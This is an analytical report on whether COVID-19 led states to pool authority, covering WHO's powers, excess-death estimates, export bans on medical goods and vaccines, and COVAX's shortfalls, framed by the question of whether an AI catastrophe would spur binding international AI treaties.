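# COVID-19 as a test of whether global catastrophe leads states to pool control

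## What is being tested, and what would count as pooled international control?

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that doctors in Wuhan, China, first identified in December 2019. Within months the virus had spread to almost every country. Governments closed borders, schools and workplaces, and began vaccinating people at the end of 2020. By the time the emergency ended in 2023, the pandemic had killed millions of people. The World Health Organization, which has 194 member states, and a binding set of international rules for outbreaks both existed before the first case, but national governments still made most of the important decisions, including those on lockdowns and vaccine purchases.

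The COVID-19 pandemic is a recent test of the claim that a global catastrophe leads states to pool control. States pool control when they give a shared body the authority to make decisions that bind them about a resource, an activity or a technology. When states only coordinate, they adjust their policies to one another, but each keeps the power to decide. The two are easy to confuse because governments tend to announce both as cooperation.

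The strongest form of the claim is that a catastrophe leads governments, including rivals, to give a shared body powers they would have refused it a year earlier. On this view, before a catastrophe, giving up authority has drawbacks that a government's voters and industries can see, while the benefit is protection against something that has not happened. Afterwards, the harm from acting alone can be counted in deaths rather than forecast, and the firms, ministries and parties that had blocked an agreement can no longer defend blocking it.

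In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues describe much of this mechanism. They expect a crisis to shorten the time for decisions and "weaken vetoes", and they cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2007–08 as precedents. Their claim is more guarded than the strong form: they write that crises often produce governance of some kind, but that its quality depends on preparation, and on four conditions in particular: how leaders frame the event, whether someone has accepted authority to act, whether institutions exist to carry decisions out, and whether the main players' incentives align. They treat COVID-19 as a cautionary tale. The guarded claim is more plausible than the strong form but harder to prove wrong, because its defenders can blame a lack of preparation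 whenever a crisis yields nothing.

Whether catastrophe leads states to pool control matters in practice to people who expect an AI catastrophe. The United States and China lead in frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), and in March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues judged that neither would accept enforceable limits. The American government had no incentive to constrain by treaty an industry it could regulate at home, and the Chinese government could not accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. If a catastrophe would change both positions, it makes sense to draft treaties now, as their paper recommends, and propose them after a warning shot (a harmful or alarming event that makes a larger future danger credible while there is still time to act). If it would not, governments will leave those treaties unsigned, and any limits will have to come from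 bargaining beforehand.

### A scale of pooling

States can give up very different amounts of authority, so "more cooperation" is too vague a result to test for. The six levels below separate these amounts. Welsh's *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic* includes two of the examples, the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, among the agreements that might offer lessons for health.

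1. Sharing information. Governments tell one another what they know, and each decides alone what to do about it. After Chernobyl, states agreed a convention under which a government must notify others of a nuclear accident whose fallout could cross a border.
2. Coordinating policy. Governments align their policies but keep the power to decide. The Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold came out of the 2007–08 crisis, and they have no legal force until national authorities write them into their own rules.
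3. Pooling money. Governments pay into a common fund and a joint board decides how to use it. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) pay subscriptions, and its executive board decides which governments may borrow and on what terms.
4. Accepting binding rules. Governments take on legal duties. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, to a fixed timetable.
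5. Accepting inspection. Outsiders enter a country to check what its government has declared. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and one member can demand an inspection of a suspect site in another.
6. Obeying a body that can overrule a government. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. The Irish government opposed the order, fought it in court and lost in 2024.

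Sharing information and coordinating policy are not pooled control, since no shared body decides anything. A common fund pools control only over the money in it. Binding rules are a borderline case. A government that agrees to a timetable has limited itself, but nobody else gains authority over it unless some body can change the timetable or rule on a breach. Inspectors have some authority over a government, but only to examine what it does. Control of an activity itself requires a body that can order a government to stop, or to do something it does not want to do. States also skip levels. They may accept a binding rule but refuse any inspection of whether they keep it, which is roughly what they had done in health by 2020.

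### What the WHO could do in January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations health agency, and its member states govern it through the yearly World Health Assembly. In January 2020, its outbreak powers came from the International Health Regulations of 2005, which states had agreed to after the 2003 SARS epidemic showed that the previous rules were outdated. The regulations are binding and take effect automatically for every state that does not object or file a reservation before a deadline. They also apply to much ordinary traffic. The definitions in WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) cover infected or contaminated persons, baggage, cargo and goods, including postal parcels and human remains.

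A government had to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event might be an international emergency. WHO could also use reports from other sources, without waiting for that notice, and ask the government concerned to verify them. If the government declined WHO's help and the risk was large enough, WHO could share what it knew with other states.

WHO's formal alarm is the declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The WHO Director-General alone decides, after consulting the country where the event is happening and taking advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts, and can declare the emergency even if that country disagrees. In slides on the mpox outbreak, WHO (2023) describes staff emailing an agenda and documents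 to the committee's members and holding the meeting by video. The committee then gives its views to the Director-General, and WHO informs governments and the public. The Director-General declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after a first round of meetings at which the experts had split.

A declaration let the Director-General issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and screening, which governments were free to ignore. A government that went further than WHO advised, for instance by closing its border, had to explain itself to WHO but faced no penalty. WHO's better-known description of COVID-19 as a pandemic, in March 2020, had no legal effect, because the regulations then contained no such category. States added one, the "pandemic emergency", in WHO's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. The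 Assembly adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement a year later.

WHO could not send investigators into a country without its government's consent, demand virus samples or fine a state for hiding an outbreak. It had no say over who exported masks or who received vaccines. Governments also did not reliably follow the regulations they had accepted, and Welsh lists this continued failure among the problems WHO faced in the pandemic.

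Money constrained WHO as much as law did. Members' compulsory dues covered about a fifth of the roughly $4.8 billion budget the Assembly approved for 2020–21. The rest had to come from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations and other donors, who tied most of that money to purposes they chose. A large donor could therefore cut WHO's income sharply without breaking any rule.

On the scale, states had already accepted binding rules in health before the pandemic, mainly duties to share information, and had pooled a modest amount of money. They had not accepted inspection, and no world health body could overrule a government. A test of the hypothesis has to measure change from that position rather than list what existed after the pandemic, because WHO had held some of those powers since 2007.

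### The size of the shock

Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023. That count misses people who died without a test, and countries differed in how doctors filled in death certificates. Researchers therefore prefer excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, whether or not anyone recorded COVID-19 as the cause. They estimate the expected number from deaths in earlier years. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)*, for example, uses a projection of the trend in each country's deaths from 2015–2019.

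The subtraction is easy where a country counts its dead promptly, but many do not. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, had monthly national figures for only 100 countries, including just 6 of the 47 in WHO's African region. Where no figures existed, they predicted deaths with a statistical model, using the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that were positive, the strictness of lockdowns and several other variables. They estimated 14.83 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with a 95 percent interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million, compared with 5.42 million reported COVID-19 deaths. India accounts for 4.74 million of the excess deaths, with an interval of 3.31 to 6.45 million, based on data from 17 of its 36 states and territories. Estimates require judgement even where records are good.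 The team first estimated 195,000 excess deaths for Germany, then cut the figure to 122,000 after finding that they had set the expected number of deaths too low.

The Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running project that estimates mortality by country, reached a similar total with a different method. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* reports 5.89 million excess deaths for 2020 (5.48 to 6.44 million) and 9.97 million for 2021 (9.26 to 10.9 million), or 15.86 million together. The two teams nearly agree about 2021. For 2020, however, Msemburi and colleagues estimate 4.47 million (3.91 to 5.07 million), and the two intervals do not overlap, so the choice of model can matter more than the uncertainty that either team states. Another estimate for the same two years is 18.2 million (17.1 to 19.6 million).

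The latest official figure for 2020 to 2023, in WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), is 22.1 million excess deaths, or about two additional deaths for every reported one. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths and world mortality 17.9 percent above the expected level. By 2023 there were about nine additional deaths for each reported one, a rise that WHO increasingly attributes to underreporting after many countries stopped widespread testing, according to Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026). The Economist's estimate, which Wilkinson and colleagues cite, has a much wider range, 19.2 to 36.3 million. These differences hardly affect the test, because if 30 million deaths would trigger the mechanism, 15 million should too. It matters more that governments in 2020 and 2021 mostly saw the reported numbers, which were around a third of the likely toll.

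The deaths were also spread very unevenly. Msemburi and colleagues estimated that mortality over the first two years was 22 percent above the expected level in the Americas and about as expected in WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China. Deaths in Peru nearly doubled. The United States had about 930,000 excess deaths. According to Global Burden of Disease figures, Japan and New Zealand had fewer deaths than normal over the two years.

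The economic loss was more evenly shared. World output shrank by about 3 percent in 2020, although the IMF had forecast in January that it would grow by 3.3 percent. In a world economy of nearly $90 trillion, that gap of about six percentage points comes to more than $5 trillion in the first year, not counting later losses, missed schooling or the debt governments took on.

### What would count for and against

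The hypothesis would gain support if the pandemic had led states to move up the scale from where they stood in January 2020. Clear cases would be a right for WHO inspectors to enter an outbreak area without the host government's consent, or a body that could divide vaccines among countries against the wishes of the governments that had bought them. A power to strike down export bans would also count, as would a large permanent fund that WHO could spend as it saw fit, though the fund would pool control only over money. The AI version of the claim concerns rivals, so the United States and China would both have to take part in the arrangement. The change would also have to come within a few years, because Wilkinson and colleagues themselves stress that the opportunity passes as attention moves on and old interests regain influence.

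It would count against the hypothesis if governments saw the harm of acting alone and still did so, wrote protections for national authority into the agreements they signed, or left the shared body or cut its funds. Stricter reporting duties, a new fund with voluntary contributions, or joint purchasing by a group of neighbouring states would be intermediate results. Each would show that catastrophe can produce cooperation, and joint purchasing might involve real pooling among a few states, but none would show that catastrophe leads rivals to hand over control. This report assesses such results by which level of the scale they reach, who joined, and whether the plans predate 2020.

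A single case can refute the claim that catastrophe is enough to make states pool control, but it cannot establish how often catastrophe helps. How much a failure counts against the hypothesis depends on whether COVID-19 was a fair test, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the extent of reform after the 2007–08 crisis to harm that struck all major economies alike, a cause that experts understood, institutions that already existed, and emergency authority concentrated in a few hands. When the pandemic began, a nearly universal health agency was already in place, and scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence before the middle of January 2020. But the death toll differed greatly between the leading powers, and nobody held authority over the response as a whole. A defender of the hypothesis can fairly cite both gaps, though the second is a weaker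 excuse because the hypothesis predicts that states will create such an authority.

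## Why did states restrict exports of medical goods?

The shortage began in China. In January and February 2020, Chinese hospitals needed far more masks and gowns than usual, and the country, normally the world's main supplier, imported more of them and exported fewer. Evenett (2020), in *Chinese whispers*, cites an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that China's medical, factory and transport workers alone would need 240 million masks a day, when Chinese factories were making 20 million. Bown, in *How COVID-19 Medical Supply Shortages Led to Extraordinary Trade and Industrial Policy*, found that other foreign suppliers did not immediately replace the missing Chinese goods in the European Union and the United States.

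Governments elsewhere began to keep what factories on their territory produced. In early March, Germany banned exports of protective gear such as masks and gloves, France announced that it would requisition every mask made there, and the Czech Republic halted exports of disinfectant, as Medical Xpress (2020) reported. The French order also covered distributors' stocks, and on 14 March the government extended it to more types of mask, according to Reed Smith's *The EU’s response to COVID-19* (2020). These measures stopped goods from reaching other EU members as well as the rest of the world, which infuriated Italy, the country with the worst outbreak in Europe.

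EU law forbids member states to restrict exports to one another, with an exception for public health. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can challenge a government's use of that exception in court. It threatened Germany with such proceedings, and Germany lifted its ban, according to Steptoe's *EU takes measures regarding trade with medical equipment*. By 15 March, Germany and France had agreed to allow exports, particularly to Italy, according to another Medical Xpress (2020) report.

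On the same day, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/402* (2020) required anyone sending masks, goggles, face shields, gloves or protective clothing out of the EU to get a licence from a national authority. The scheme ran for six weeks. In a joint statement on 26 March, EU leaders said the licences should lead to the full lifting of bans on exports between member states. The Commission had therefore overruled national governments during an emergency, but it did so with powers it already held, and the members' solidarity with one another came partly at the expense of countries outside the EU.

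The EU had no surplus of these goods to protect. Hallak (2020), in *EU export authorisation scheme for personal protection equipment*, notes that it had run trade deficits in them for a decade, and that imports of them came to as little as 0.05 percent of EU output in 2019. A milder second scheme, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/568* (2020), began on 26 April. It dropped gloves and face shields, exempted Norway, Switzerland, the western Balkans and other neighbours, and required national authorities to approve humanitarian shipments.

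Other large producers did much the same. The United States restricted exports of respirators, surgical masks and gloves in April, with exemptions for Canada and Mexico. India stopped exporting many medicines. After negotiations with the White House, it released hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment. Small importers had less to bargain with. Jamaica, for example, bought more than half of its imported respirators, masks and gloves from the United States, according to an economist quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Export Restrictions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020).

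### How many governments restricted exports

The two main counts of export curbs measured different things. One came from Global Trade Alert, a monitoring project at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland that looks for measures itself. By 21 March 2020, its founder had found 46 export curbs on medical supplies by 54 governments since the start of the year (Evenett 2020). Governments outnumbered curbs because one measure can bind several governments, as the EU's did. By 4 September the count had reached 202 controls in 91 jurisdictions, covering medical goods and medicines but not food. It included bans, licences, quotas, requisitions, rules reserving part of a factory's output for the home market, and official pressure on firms not to ship abroad.

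The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the global trade rules, counted countries rather than measures. Its *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020) put the number with export restrictions at 80 countries and customs territories on 23 April, counting each EU member separately. That figure covers any product a government restricted because of the pandemic, including food and toilet paper. The secretariat compiled it from government websites, other international bodies and the news because only 13 members (39 if EU states are counted individually) had reported their measures. Members had up to six months to report, so a short ban could end before its report was due.

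Evenett also counted 228 steps by 105 jurisdictions to make medical imports easier. Most came from governments that had been taxing these imports. The steps helped supplies move but required no sacrifice from the governments that took them, because each wanted the goods.

### What trade law allowed

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the central treaty in WTO law, prohibits export bans and quotas but exempts restrictions "temporarily applied to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of food or other essential products. In March 2020, masks fitted that description in almost any country. A government whose measure fell outside the exemption could invoke Article XX, which permits measures necessary to protect human health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism.

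Under Article XX, a government that restricts exports has broken a rule and must justify doing so, and a complainant can point to less restrictive alternatives. If the Article XI exemption applies, the rule does not cover the restriction in the first place. Past rulings limit the exemption to measures that meet a temporary need and to shortages of decisive importance. But the government imposing the restriction is the first to judge whether it meets these conditions, and the restriction takes effect at once.

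The World Trade Organization (WTO) had no quick way to suspend an export restriction. A government that objected had to start with consultations, normally for up to 60 days, before asking for a panel of adjudicators. The EU's first export licence scheme would have expired before the consultations ended. Panels usually take more than a year, cannot order a government to lift a measure during a case, and award no compensation for harm already done. The WTO's appeal body had also stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing government could appeal and leave the case unresolved.

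Pelc (2020), in *Can COVID-Era Export Restrictions Be Deterred?*, argues that trade rules on export restrictions are deliberately weak. For 70 years trade negotiators had recognised that governments would not accept strict limits on export bans, because they expected to need such bans in a crisis. He cites a GATT secretariat paper from 1974 that gave the same explanation for the lack of progress. This counts against the claim that catastrophe leads states to pool control, because governments had anticipated emergencies and written the rules to give themselves more freedom during them.

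Political pressure did not stop states from restricting exports. The G20 group of large economies asked that emergency measures be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, but Welsh points out that it did not call for an end to the export bans in the crucial early months.

### How one ban leads to another

An export ban can make sense for each government that adopts it and still leave most of them worse off. In an invented example, countries A, B, C and D export 40, 30, 20 and 10 million masks a month. A mask sells for $1.00, and the price rises by one cent for every million masks withdrawn from the world market. Factories sell to the highest bidder, so hospitals in an exporting country must match the world price or go without. B's government will therefore ban exports if the price passes $1.30, C's if it passes $1.60 and D's if it passes $1.80. If A has an outbreak and bans exports,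 the price rises to $1.40, so B bans them too. That raises the price to $1.70, which leads C to ban exports, and the price then reaches $1.90, which leads D to do the same.

| Event | Masks left on the world market (millions a month) | World price |
|---|---|---|
| Before any ban | 100 | $1.00 |
| A bans exports | 60 | $1.40 |
| B follows | 30 | $1.70 |
| C follows | 10 | $1.90 |
| D follows | 0 | no exports left to buy |

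At $1.00, B, C and D would all have kept exporting. A's ban pushes the price above B's limit, so B bans exports too, which pushes the price above C's limit, and so on until countries without factories can buy nothing. This happens even though no government in the example is hostile to any other. If A had held back only half its exports, the price would have risen only to $1.20 and no other country would have restricted its exports.

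The WTO's secretariat described the same domino effect in April 2020 and added that a ban can hurt the country that imposes it, because lower prices at home give manufacturers less reason to expand and higher prices abroad reward smuggling. There is some direct evidence that governments reacted to one another. One of the Commission's stated reasons for the March licence scheme was that other countries, some of them traditional suppliers to the EU, had already restricted exports. The timing of the bans is weaker evidence. Evenett's map shows controls spreading west with the virus, which could have happened because bans caused further bans or because each government responded to its own outbreak.

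The effect of export restrictions on medical prices is hard to isolate because demand surged in the same weeks. It is easier to estimate for food. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments' efforts to shield their own markets, through export curbs and lower import tariffs, caused about 45 percent of the rise in the world price of rice in 2006–08 and almost 30 percent of the rise for wheat. The evidence for medical goods is fragmentary. Pelc reports that Quebec bought 300,000 face shields from a hockey equipment maker at $6 each, around five times the price of the Chinese equivalent. This price reflects the cost of replacing imports quickly, but it is weak evidence of how much bans contributed to that cost.

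Food exports show that a crisis need not produce a rush of bans. Evenett counted 53 export controls on food in 2020, about a quarter of the number on medical goods, and they were not concentrated in March and April. One explanation, which he takes from Bown, is that after the price spike of 2007–08 governments had set up a shared system for reporting food stocks and prices, so they could see that there was enough. No such system existed for masks. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because there was enough food in 2020 but too few masks, and better information would have calmed governments less if it had confirmed the shortage.

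### Vaccine exports in 2021

By early 2021 governments had seen the effects of the mask bans, but the EU still restricted vaccine exports. In January AstraZeneca told the EU that it would deliver far fewer doses in the first quarter than planned. The EU had reserved those doses under an advance purchase agreement, a contract signed before a vaccine is approved or made. On 30 January the Commission began to require licences for vaccine exports by companies that had such contracts with the EU. It exempted exports to many neighbouring countries and deliveries to poorer countries through COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines. In March it tightened the rules, telling national authorities to consider whether the destination country restricted its own exports and how much of its population it had already vaccinated.

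The EU's export authorisation scheme for COVID-19 vaccines blocked very little. By October 2021 the EU had exported more than a billion doses. The best-known refusal came that March, when Italy stopped about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia. The scheme may still have deterred exports, because a manufacturer that expected a refusal had reason not to apply. The Commission let it lapse at the end of 2021.

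India's halt to vaccine exports did more damage. Pelc had already identified India as the heaviest user of export restrictions in the first months of the pandemic and the supplier of over half the world's vaccines. The Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence, was also the main early supplier to COVAX. In late March 2021, as infections surged at home, the Indian government held back exports without announcing a formal ban. Deliveries to COVAX did not resume until late November, and the interruption contributed to the scheme's shortfall.

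The United States kept vaccines at home mainly through contracts. Under the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, the government can require suppliers to fill its orders before anyone else's. It used this power with vaccine makers and the firms that sold them filters, bags and other materials. American officials correctly said that they had not banned exports of these materials, but foreign manufacturers had to wait for them. In April the head of the Serum Institute publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo. The United States agreed later that month to send materials to India, and in June it stopped giving priority to orders for three vaccines it was not using. A count of formal export bans would include neither the American contracts nor India's halt to vaccine exports.

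### Who held back, and when the restrictions ended

Evenett found no export curbs on medical goods in Canada, Japan, Mexico or New Zealand, and Australia only stopped people from sending abroad protective gear they had bought in shops. A common explanation for this restraint is that governments that depend on imports fear being cut off in return. In the invented example, if B bought its mask fabric from D and feared losing it, B might accept a price of $1.50 instead of $1.30 rather than restrict its own exports, and the chain of restrictions would stop with A.

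Pelc tested whether retaliation of this kind occurred, using 10,261 restrictions recorded up to the end of May 2020, each covering one country's exports of a particular product to a particular partner. The countries that imposed the most restrictions did not face more restrictions from the countries they had targeted. He concludes that big producers such as India were shielded because their customers could not risk retaliating, while a country like Canada had to restrain itself. The data support the claim about big producers better than the claim about restraint, which depends largely on the Canadian example because his sample includes only governments that had restricted something. He also counted every measure equally, whatever the volume of trade.

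Dependence on foreign suppliers seems to have affected which countries governments cut off more than whether they imposed controls. The EU restricted exports of protective gear even though it was a net importer, but it exempted neighbours whose factories were part of the same supply chains. The United States exempted Canada and Mexico after 3M, which makes respirators in several countries, publicly warned that halting exports would provoke retaliation and leave the country with fewer respirators. During the vaccine dispute of March 2021, the EU threatened to block shipments to Britain but never did, and the Pfizer vaccine made in Belgium used ingredients from a factory in Yorkshire. Italy did block a shipment to Australia, which supplied nothing comparable, but it gave Australia's very low number of cases as a reason.

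Governments began to lift restrictions in May 2020, as production caught up. Chinese output of N95 respirators in April was 38 times its February level. The EU let its licences for protective gear lapse on 26 May, and the Commission said they had served their purpose (EU Reporter, *Requirement for export authorization for personal protective equipment comes to its end*). *COVID-era Trade Policy Interventions Affecting Medical Goods* (Evenett, 2022) reports that some governments reversed course quickly once they saw the side effects, while others acted very slowly or not at all.

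Estimates of how quickly states lifted their restrictions differ by source. According to WTO figures, members had repealed about 28 percent of their pandemic trade restrictions by mid-May 2020, as tralac, a South African trade law centre, reports, and 39 percent of those on goods by mid-October, according to Manila Bulletin's *WTO marked decline in trade restrictions amid pandemic* (2020). Of 117 export restrictions on the WTO's list, 45 remained in October 2021, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Unrepealed trade restrictive measures worth $1.5tr imposed on world imports*. IDOS's *Export Curbs on Essential Goods in the Wake of COVID-19* (2021), which uses Global Trade Alert's data, reports much slower removal, with 147 medical curbs in force at the peak in April 2020 and 99 still due to be in force at the end of 2021. Part of the gap probably comes from method, since the WTO asks governments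 to check its entries and Global Trade Alert includes informal measures. Global Trade Alert (2020) also found that 68 of the 110 curbs in force in November 2020 had no end date, and such curbs stay on the list until they are repealed.

By October 2022 the WTO's list was down to 27 export restrictions. G20 members maintained 63 percent of them, according to Global Trade Review's *WTO urges a reversal of G20 trade-restrictive measures as inflation soars*, although the group had promised its measures would be temporary. WTO (2023) counted 21 in May 2023, the month the WHO ended the emergency. It also noted that governments had often replaced their early bans with quotas and licences, which let some goods through but left the decision to national governments.

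The experience did not lead governments to tighten the law. In June 2022, trade ministers at the WTO promised restraint in any future use of export restrictions and repeated that emergency measures should be targeted and temporary. But they left Article XI and its exemption unchanged and gave no one the power to suspend an export ban.

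## Why were vaccines not pooled?

Export bans explain only part of the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, because most doses had a buyer long before they reached a border. Vaccines offered a better opportunity for pooling than masks did, because in early 2020 nobody owned any, no government knew whose scientists would succeed, and governments had months to agree on how to divide the doses. Governments created a shared scheme, COVAX, and nearly all of them took part. But those that could afford it also bought vaccines for themselves, and COVAX had no claim on those doses.

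### The plan for COVAX

COVAX began in April 2020 as the vaccine arm of an international programme for COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines. WHO led COVAX with CEPI, which funds vaccine research, and Gavi, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi's chief executive set out the plan that September in *COVAX explained* (Berkley, 2020).

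1. Governments joined in one of two groups. Richer ones paid for their own doses and could ask for enough to cover between 10 and 50 percent of their population. Donors paid for 92 poorer countries through a separate fund, the Advance Market Commitment.
2. COVAX signed advance purchase agreements with several manufacturers. Firms are normally reluctant to build production lines for a vaccine that regulators may reject, and money paid in advance let them start early. Berkley put the chance of success at about 7 percent for a vaccine not yet tested in people and 20 percent for one in clinical trials, so COVAX had to back many at once.
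3. As regulators approved vaccines, COVAX would offer doses to all members at the same rate, in proportion to population. No country would receive enough for more than 20 percent of its people until every country in its group had been offered that much.
4. If doses were still scarce after that, COVAX would take account of need. *Fair allocation mechanism for COVID-19 vaccines through the COVAX Facility* (2020) names two criteria, the threat from the virus in each country and the country's vulnerability.
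5. By the end of 2021 COVAX would have 2 billion doses, enough for a billion people at two doses each.

COVAX's terms accommodated governments that were also buying vaccines elsewhere. Gavi's *COVAX Facility Explainer* gives the cost of the 42 million doses needed to cover 30 percent of a country of 70 million people. A government that committed to buying the vaccines COVAX allotted to it would pay $67.2 million in advance and guarantee another $375.9 million. A government that wanted the option to refuse any particular vaccine, which was useful if it already had a contract for that one, would pay $130.2 million in advance and guarantee $16.8 million. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* notes that COVAX encouraged self-financing members to treat the facility as insurance in case their own deals failed.

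COVAX also kept the two groups' money apart, so a shortage of donations would not delay deliveries to countries that paid for themselves. *The devil's in the detail* describes this as two separate buying clubs. COVAX pooled money and gave a shared body the power to divide whatever that money bought. Even if everything had gone to plan, it could not have moved further up the scale, because no member had agreed to give up doses it bought alone. China joined in October 2020. The United States refused to join under President Trump and pledged money under President Biden in 2021.

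### National contracts came first

Welsh notes that the Trump administration tried early in the pandemic to secure exclusive access to a vaccine in development. *Between the High Ideals and Reality* reports that France, also early on, helped to launch the programme that COVAX belonged to and at about the same time formed a vaccine-buying alliance with Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, although the four also intended some of the doses for low-income countries.

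*COVID-19 vaccine inequity in African low-income countries* reports that by mid-August 2020 the United States had secured 800 million doses and Britain 340 million. That was more than two doses for each American and about five for each person in Britain. COVAX asked its self-financing members for their first payments by 9 October, almost two months later. Mariângela Simão, a WHO official, told the Pulitzer Center that governments were negotiating many of these deals while COVAX was being set up, and that the deals were "a danger in a way" to the plan.

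The contracts reserved much of the most successful manufacturers' output. *Which roads lead to access?* found that Pfizer had committed 67 percent of its doses to high-income countries and Moderna 80 percent. Novavax had committed 48 percent to COVAX, but WHO did not approve its vaccine until December 2021. India's export halt cut off COVAX's other main supplier for most of that year.

*COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of the initial rollout, counts the doses each group of countries had procured by mid-February 2022. Dividing these totals by population gives the approximate number of doses per person.

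| Country group | Doses procured (billions) | Doses per person | Share bought through COVAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.4% |
| Upper-middle income (including China) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.9% |
| Lower-middle income (including India) | 3.9 | 1.2 | 21.4% |
| Low income | 0.3 | 0.5 | 53.3% |

Poor countries waited longer than these figures suggest. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 1 October 2021, low-income countries had given only 3.6 doses per 100 people, while high-income and upper-middle-income countries had given more than 100.

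COVAX's first doses reached India in January 2021 and other subsidised countries in February, whereas poor countries usually wait years for a new vaccine. But Taylor points out in *What have we learned in one year of COVAX?* that a year after its launch COVAX had delivered only 43 million doses, 2 percent of its goal for 2021. COVAX later cut that goal from 2 billion doses to 930 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine*.

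COVAX ended the year with slightly under a billion doses. Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, an evaluation that Gavi commissioned from outside consultants, report that 833 million of these went to subsidised countries, compared with the 950 million planned. Self-financing members received only about 120 million, although COVAX had planned to buy roughly 950 million with their money. Most of the shortfall against the original target was therefore in doses for self-financing members. Some of these members no longer needed the doses and others were still waiting for them, but the totals do not separate the two groups. Delay harmed subsidised countries more than the shortfall did, since most of their doses arrived late in the year.

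Cooper and colleagues conclude that COVAX's designers expected rich countries to buy elsewhere but did not foresee how much or how aggressively they would buy. The evaluators could not establish whether COVAX's early shortage of cash also delayed its contracts. COVAX's own rules were part of the problem. Until September 2021 it ignored doses that countries had obtained elsewhere, so a member with its own contracts could receive the same share as one with none.

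Donations increased supply but left donors in control. In June 2021 the G7, a group of rich democracies, pledged 870 million doses over the following year, when an estimated 11 billion were needed to vaccinate 70 percent of the world. Donors then reserved many of their doses for particular countries, as WHO complains in *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022*. By then, COVAX's independent allocation group had approved the destination of 730 million doses, less than a tenth of those given worldwide. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had supplied nearly all of the 2 billion doses it had originally aimed to supply in 2021. In *What was the COVAX Facility?*, Gavi credits the scheme with preventing 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries.

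### Why a government keeps doses that would save more lives abroad

A hypothetical example shows why a government might keep doses that other countries need more. The government has bought vaccine for 30 million people, which arrives in three batches of 10 million courses. The oldest people at home receive the first batch, so each later batch would save fewer lives there. A batch sent abroad would go to old people in countries that have no vaccine.

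| Batch | Recipients at home | Lives saved at home | Lives saved if sent abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People over 65 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | People aged 40 to 64 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | People under 40 | 500 | 20,000 |

Keeping all three batches saves 24,500 lives, while keeping the first and sending the other two abroad saves 60,000. But a government that answers only to its own voters will keep all three if those voters count only deaths at home, because even the third batch saves 500 lives there. If voters gave a death abroad more than one-fortieth of the weight of a death at home, the government would do better to send the third batch. If they gave it more than one-fifth, the government would do better to send the second as well.

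Self-interest could also lead a government to share vaccines. If sending its third batch of doses abroad slowed the virus enough to prevent 600 deaths at home, the government would send them even if its voters cared only about themselves. But that benefit is uncertain and comes later, and the country would also gain if another government sent doses instead.

A pool is more attractive before anyone knows which vaccines will work, because every government then risks ending up with none. But rich governments could reduce that risk on their own by signing contracts for several vaccines. If each vaccine in trials has a 20 percent chance of success, and one failure does not make another more likely, a government with a contract for one vaccine has a 20 percent chance of getting one that works. With contracts for six different vaccines, its chance is 74 percent, and with ten it is 89 percent. A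 government with that many contracts gains little from joining a pool, and if several of the vaccines succeed, it has far more doses than it needs.

### How many deaths unequal access caused

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths (19.1 to 20.4 million) in 185 countries, excluding China, between December 2020 and December 2021. It fitted a model of the epidemic to excess deaths, then ran the model again without vaccines. When the model was fitted to officially reported deaths instead, the estimate was 14.4 million.

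These ranges cover only the uncertainty within the model. Watson and colleagues assumed that transmission would have followed the same path without vaccines, apart from the effect of immunity. But many governments would have kept or reimposed restrictions, so the model's estimate of deaths prevented is probably too high. A 2025 study by John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented far fewer deaths, about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. If the lower estimate is right, unequal access also caused fewer deaths than the other models suggest.

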